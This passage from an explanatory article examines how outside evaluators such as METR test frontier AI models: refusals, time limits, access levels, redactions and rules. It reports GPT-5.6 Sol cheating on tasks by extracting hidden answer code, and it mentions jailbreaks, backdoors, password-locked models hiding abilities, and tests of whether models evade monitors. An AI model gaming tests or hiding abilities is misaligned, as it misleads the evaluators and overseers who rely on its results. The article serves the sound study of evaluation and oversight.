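The internal models matter more for the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The later internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. An outsider with every public score could therefore have reasonably reached a conclusion that the internal results make less likely.

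The estimate's interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR's overall judgement that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

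### When the model refuses

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions about dangerous biology. It refuses 30 and gets 56 of the other 70 right. The tester could report either of two scores:

- counting refusals as wrong answers: 56 / 100 = 56%
- leaving refusals out: 56 / 70 = 80%

If the model had answered the 30 questions it refused, it might have got none or all of them right, so its score could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. As with timeouts, leaving out refused questions overstates the model's ability if the safeguards mostly block the hardest ones.

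Someone testing whether the product is safe can count refusals as successes, but a government that wants to know what the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards needs a different test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe how a company can make that test possible. It can supply a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and switch off the separate filters that screen prompts and replies. It can also show testers the model's full reasoning, which helps them tell a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a real lack of ability.

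Testers with access to only the public product can do none of this. Charnock and colleagues add that rate limits may prevent them from running enough trials to get a statistically meaningful result.

### A week before release

Testers who do get a model early often have little time with it. METR received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 one week before OpenAI released the final version in February 2025. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

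METR said that lack of time had limited its 2025 test of OpenAI's o3. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it had used only "simple agent scaffolds" and that more elicitation would probably raise the score. The published result was therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of o3's best performance. Greenblatt needed six days just to design the method that raised GPT-4o's score on ARC-AGI, and Palisade spent several weeks improving its agent for InterCode-CTF. A tester with one week for the whole evaluation is unlikely to find similar gains.

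More generous access doesn't guarantee a clear result. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, along with OpenAI's instructions for using Codex. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon for tasks that it completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

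| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, partly because of benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. A tester who saw only which tasks the model had passed could have reported a time horizon more than 20 times as long as METR's standard estimate.

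### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic went much further than a pre-release test. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

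The access let METR compare the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

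METR suggested that describing the figure as roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. The public wording is true of 1.97 but also of 1.2, and readers could not tell which was closer. The difference also mattered for Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

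METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

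Internal information can also mislead the people who have it. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these polls very little weight. A researcher may write an experiment in an hour instead of a day but still wait just as long for a training run, so even if staff do hands-on work 12 times faster, models may improve only twice as fast.

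Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz reports that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

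This matters because, as METR points out, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another team with the same access might have reached a different estimate. METR says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers are still better off than in August, when they had only Anthropic's own account.

### What each kind of access reveals

Researchers have proposed ways to give outsiders more than a chat window without giving them the model itself. Shevlane introduced structured access in 2022, and Bucknall and Trager developed it in 2023 for researchers who study models through an API. In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that audits need more than black-box access. They found black-box methods unreliable for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular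 input triggers.

Charnock and colleagues build on this work by separating access to the model, information about it and time to test it. For the model, they distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access. They use "black-box" a little more broadly than usual, to include special versions of the model and a view of its reasoning:

| Access | What a tester can find out | Level |
|---|---|---|
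| Helpful-only version | Whether refusals hide an ability | Black-box |
| Filters switched off | How much of the protection comes from the filters | Black-box |
| Full reasoning | Whether the model refused, held back or couldn't do the task | Black-box |
| Probabilities of possible next tokens | How likely an answer is, with fewer runs | Grey-box |
| Further training on the tester's data | Abilities that the model doesn't normally show | Grey-box |
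| A view of some internal signals | Weaknesses that prompts alone miss | Grey-box |
| The power to change internal signals and the training objective | Hidden abilities or behaviour that no prompt brought out | White-box |

Token probabilities are a simple example of why deeper access helps. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter and picks the right one 30% of the time. A tester with black-box access has to estimate this rate by repeating the question. After 100 runs the standard error is

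√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

and reducing it to one point would take 2,100 runs. A tester who can see the probabilities reads the 30% from a single reply. The saving is smaller for models that reason first, because the probability of each letter then depends on the reasoning, which differs from run to run.

Further training is most useful when a tester suspects that a model has an ability it doesn't use. White-box methods change the model's internal signals as it runs, and researchers have tried them on models like the password-locked ones described earlier.

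Information about a model can be as valuable to testers as access to it. Details of the training data help them guess which dangerous abilities the model may have learned. If they can read a product's hidden instructions, they can better tell whether a failure comes from a rule or a real limit. With the company's own test results, they can check whether a published score used safeguards or a special scaffold. Outsiders who tried to explain the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's FrontierMath scores for o3 lacked this kind of information.

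Charnock and colleagues define three levels that combine model access and information. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they think might suit a small update to an existing model. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a step change in ability or a release decision that depends on the results.

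METR's recent work doesn't fit neatly into these levels. METR had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol than most testers get, but that access was still black-box by this definition. At Anthropic, its access was unusual mainly because of the information it received. Reporting only a level would hide that difference, so it seems better to state the model access, information and time separately.

The proposals so far mainly help organisations that have an agreement with a company. Independent researchers who try to get past a model's safeguards may be breaking the terms of service and could lose their accounts. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test in good faith. The cost of API access is another obstacle, so *Frontier Lag* recommended that funders pay for it. Independent researchers would also benefit from keeping access to models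 after newer ones replace them. Charnock and colleagues point out that others can't repeat a test without this access. Tests of the chat version of GPT-5.6 Sol will soon be impossible to repeat for this reason.

### Leaks, workload and dependence

Companies have reasons to limit access. An outsider can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. Testers who study a model's filters or retrain it may produce instructions for getting past its safeguards, which would help attackers if leaked. Evaluators who work with several companies could also accidentally pass technical knowledge between them.

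Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort these dangers into seven categories. Their paper, for the British defence think tank RUSI, covers:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen passwords or keys
- access that persists when it should have ended

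The paper rates each risk for six kinds of access, from sending prompts to using the company's computing infrastructure. The ratings come from three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, including people from AI companies. Google supported the project. The ratings are informed opinions about what could go wrong and don't measure how often it does.

METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, outsiders probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. They failed, and METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. Both were ordinary security problems that could affect any organisation, and neither required a clever attack on a model. Two incidents at one evaluator can't establish how large the security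 risk is, but they suggest that basic security deserves as much attention as more exotic dangers.

Most of the proposed remedies are also ordinary. The company can keep the model on its own servers and let testers work through an API or in its offices. It can give them temporary accounts, limit each person's access to what the task requires, and log what they do. Some researchers hope that cryptographic tools and secure enclaves (protected computing environments) will eventually allow deeper tests without exposing secrets. According to Charnock and colleagues, these tools still need to become more efficient for large computations, and secure enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

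All this takes staff time, often just before a release, when a company has least to spare. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation and use standard terms instead of negotiating every time. They argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the burden, since companies already arrange outside tests that no law requires. But companies have volunteered only for the access they now give, which is weak evidence that white-box access would also be worth the burden to them.

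Testers' dependence on the company is harder to fix. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided it with access and tokens. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but a company that disliked an evaluator's findings could decline to invite that evaluator back.

Contracts can also restrict what evaluators publish. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that the teams would check only for confidential information. It says it changed none of its conclusions. Still, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

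Anthropic offered better terms in October 2026. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up any veto over what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model design details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

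For the November assessment, by contrast, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, perhaps because the work began two months before the company announced the new terms. Under those narrower terms, readers might have seen more of the evidence. How much more depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets the redaction categories. METR's right to object publicly gives the company some reason not to interpret them too broadly.

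Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. METR's researchers have similar daily access, but they are in Anthropic's offices by invitation, whereas bank examiners have legal authority to be there.

### What the rules require and what companies do

The most specific rules come from the European Union, whose AI Act, passed in 2024, introduced obligations to evaluate models. A code of practice for general-purpose AI sets more detailed rules for the companies that sign it. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories have to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most about a quarter of that time.

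The code is much vaguer about the depth of access. Appropriate access can follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but the code doesn't define what these mean in practice. Charnock and colleagues interpret them as AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, and expect the standards to change. If they are right, a company could meet the lowest standard by giving testers black-box access and minimal information. Testers could then find obvious dangers, but couldn't rule out an ability that takes further training to reveal.

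A drawback of the fixed 20-day period is that the company may keep changing the model, so testers may receive a different version from the one customers get. The company could freeze the model early, which would delay the release, or let testers repeat their most important tests on the final version.

Elsewhere, access depends mostly on voluntary agreements. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has made such agreements with developers and tested models before release. The UK's AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

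Companies now give some outsiders much more than a week with a finished model. METR's list of its work for 2026 includes three-week tests of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. The tests examined whether a model that appears to behave well has merely learned to avoid detection, which METR thinks no ordinary pre-release evaluation can determine. But these examples come from a few companies and one particularly well-connected evaluator, so they don't show what access a typical outside tester gets.

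Access alone is also not enough. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. So far, nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat the November assessment or read the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let lawmakers see the full assessment without the company's consent.
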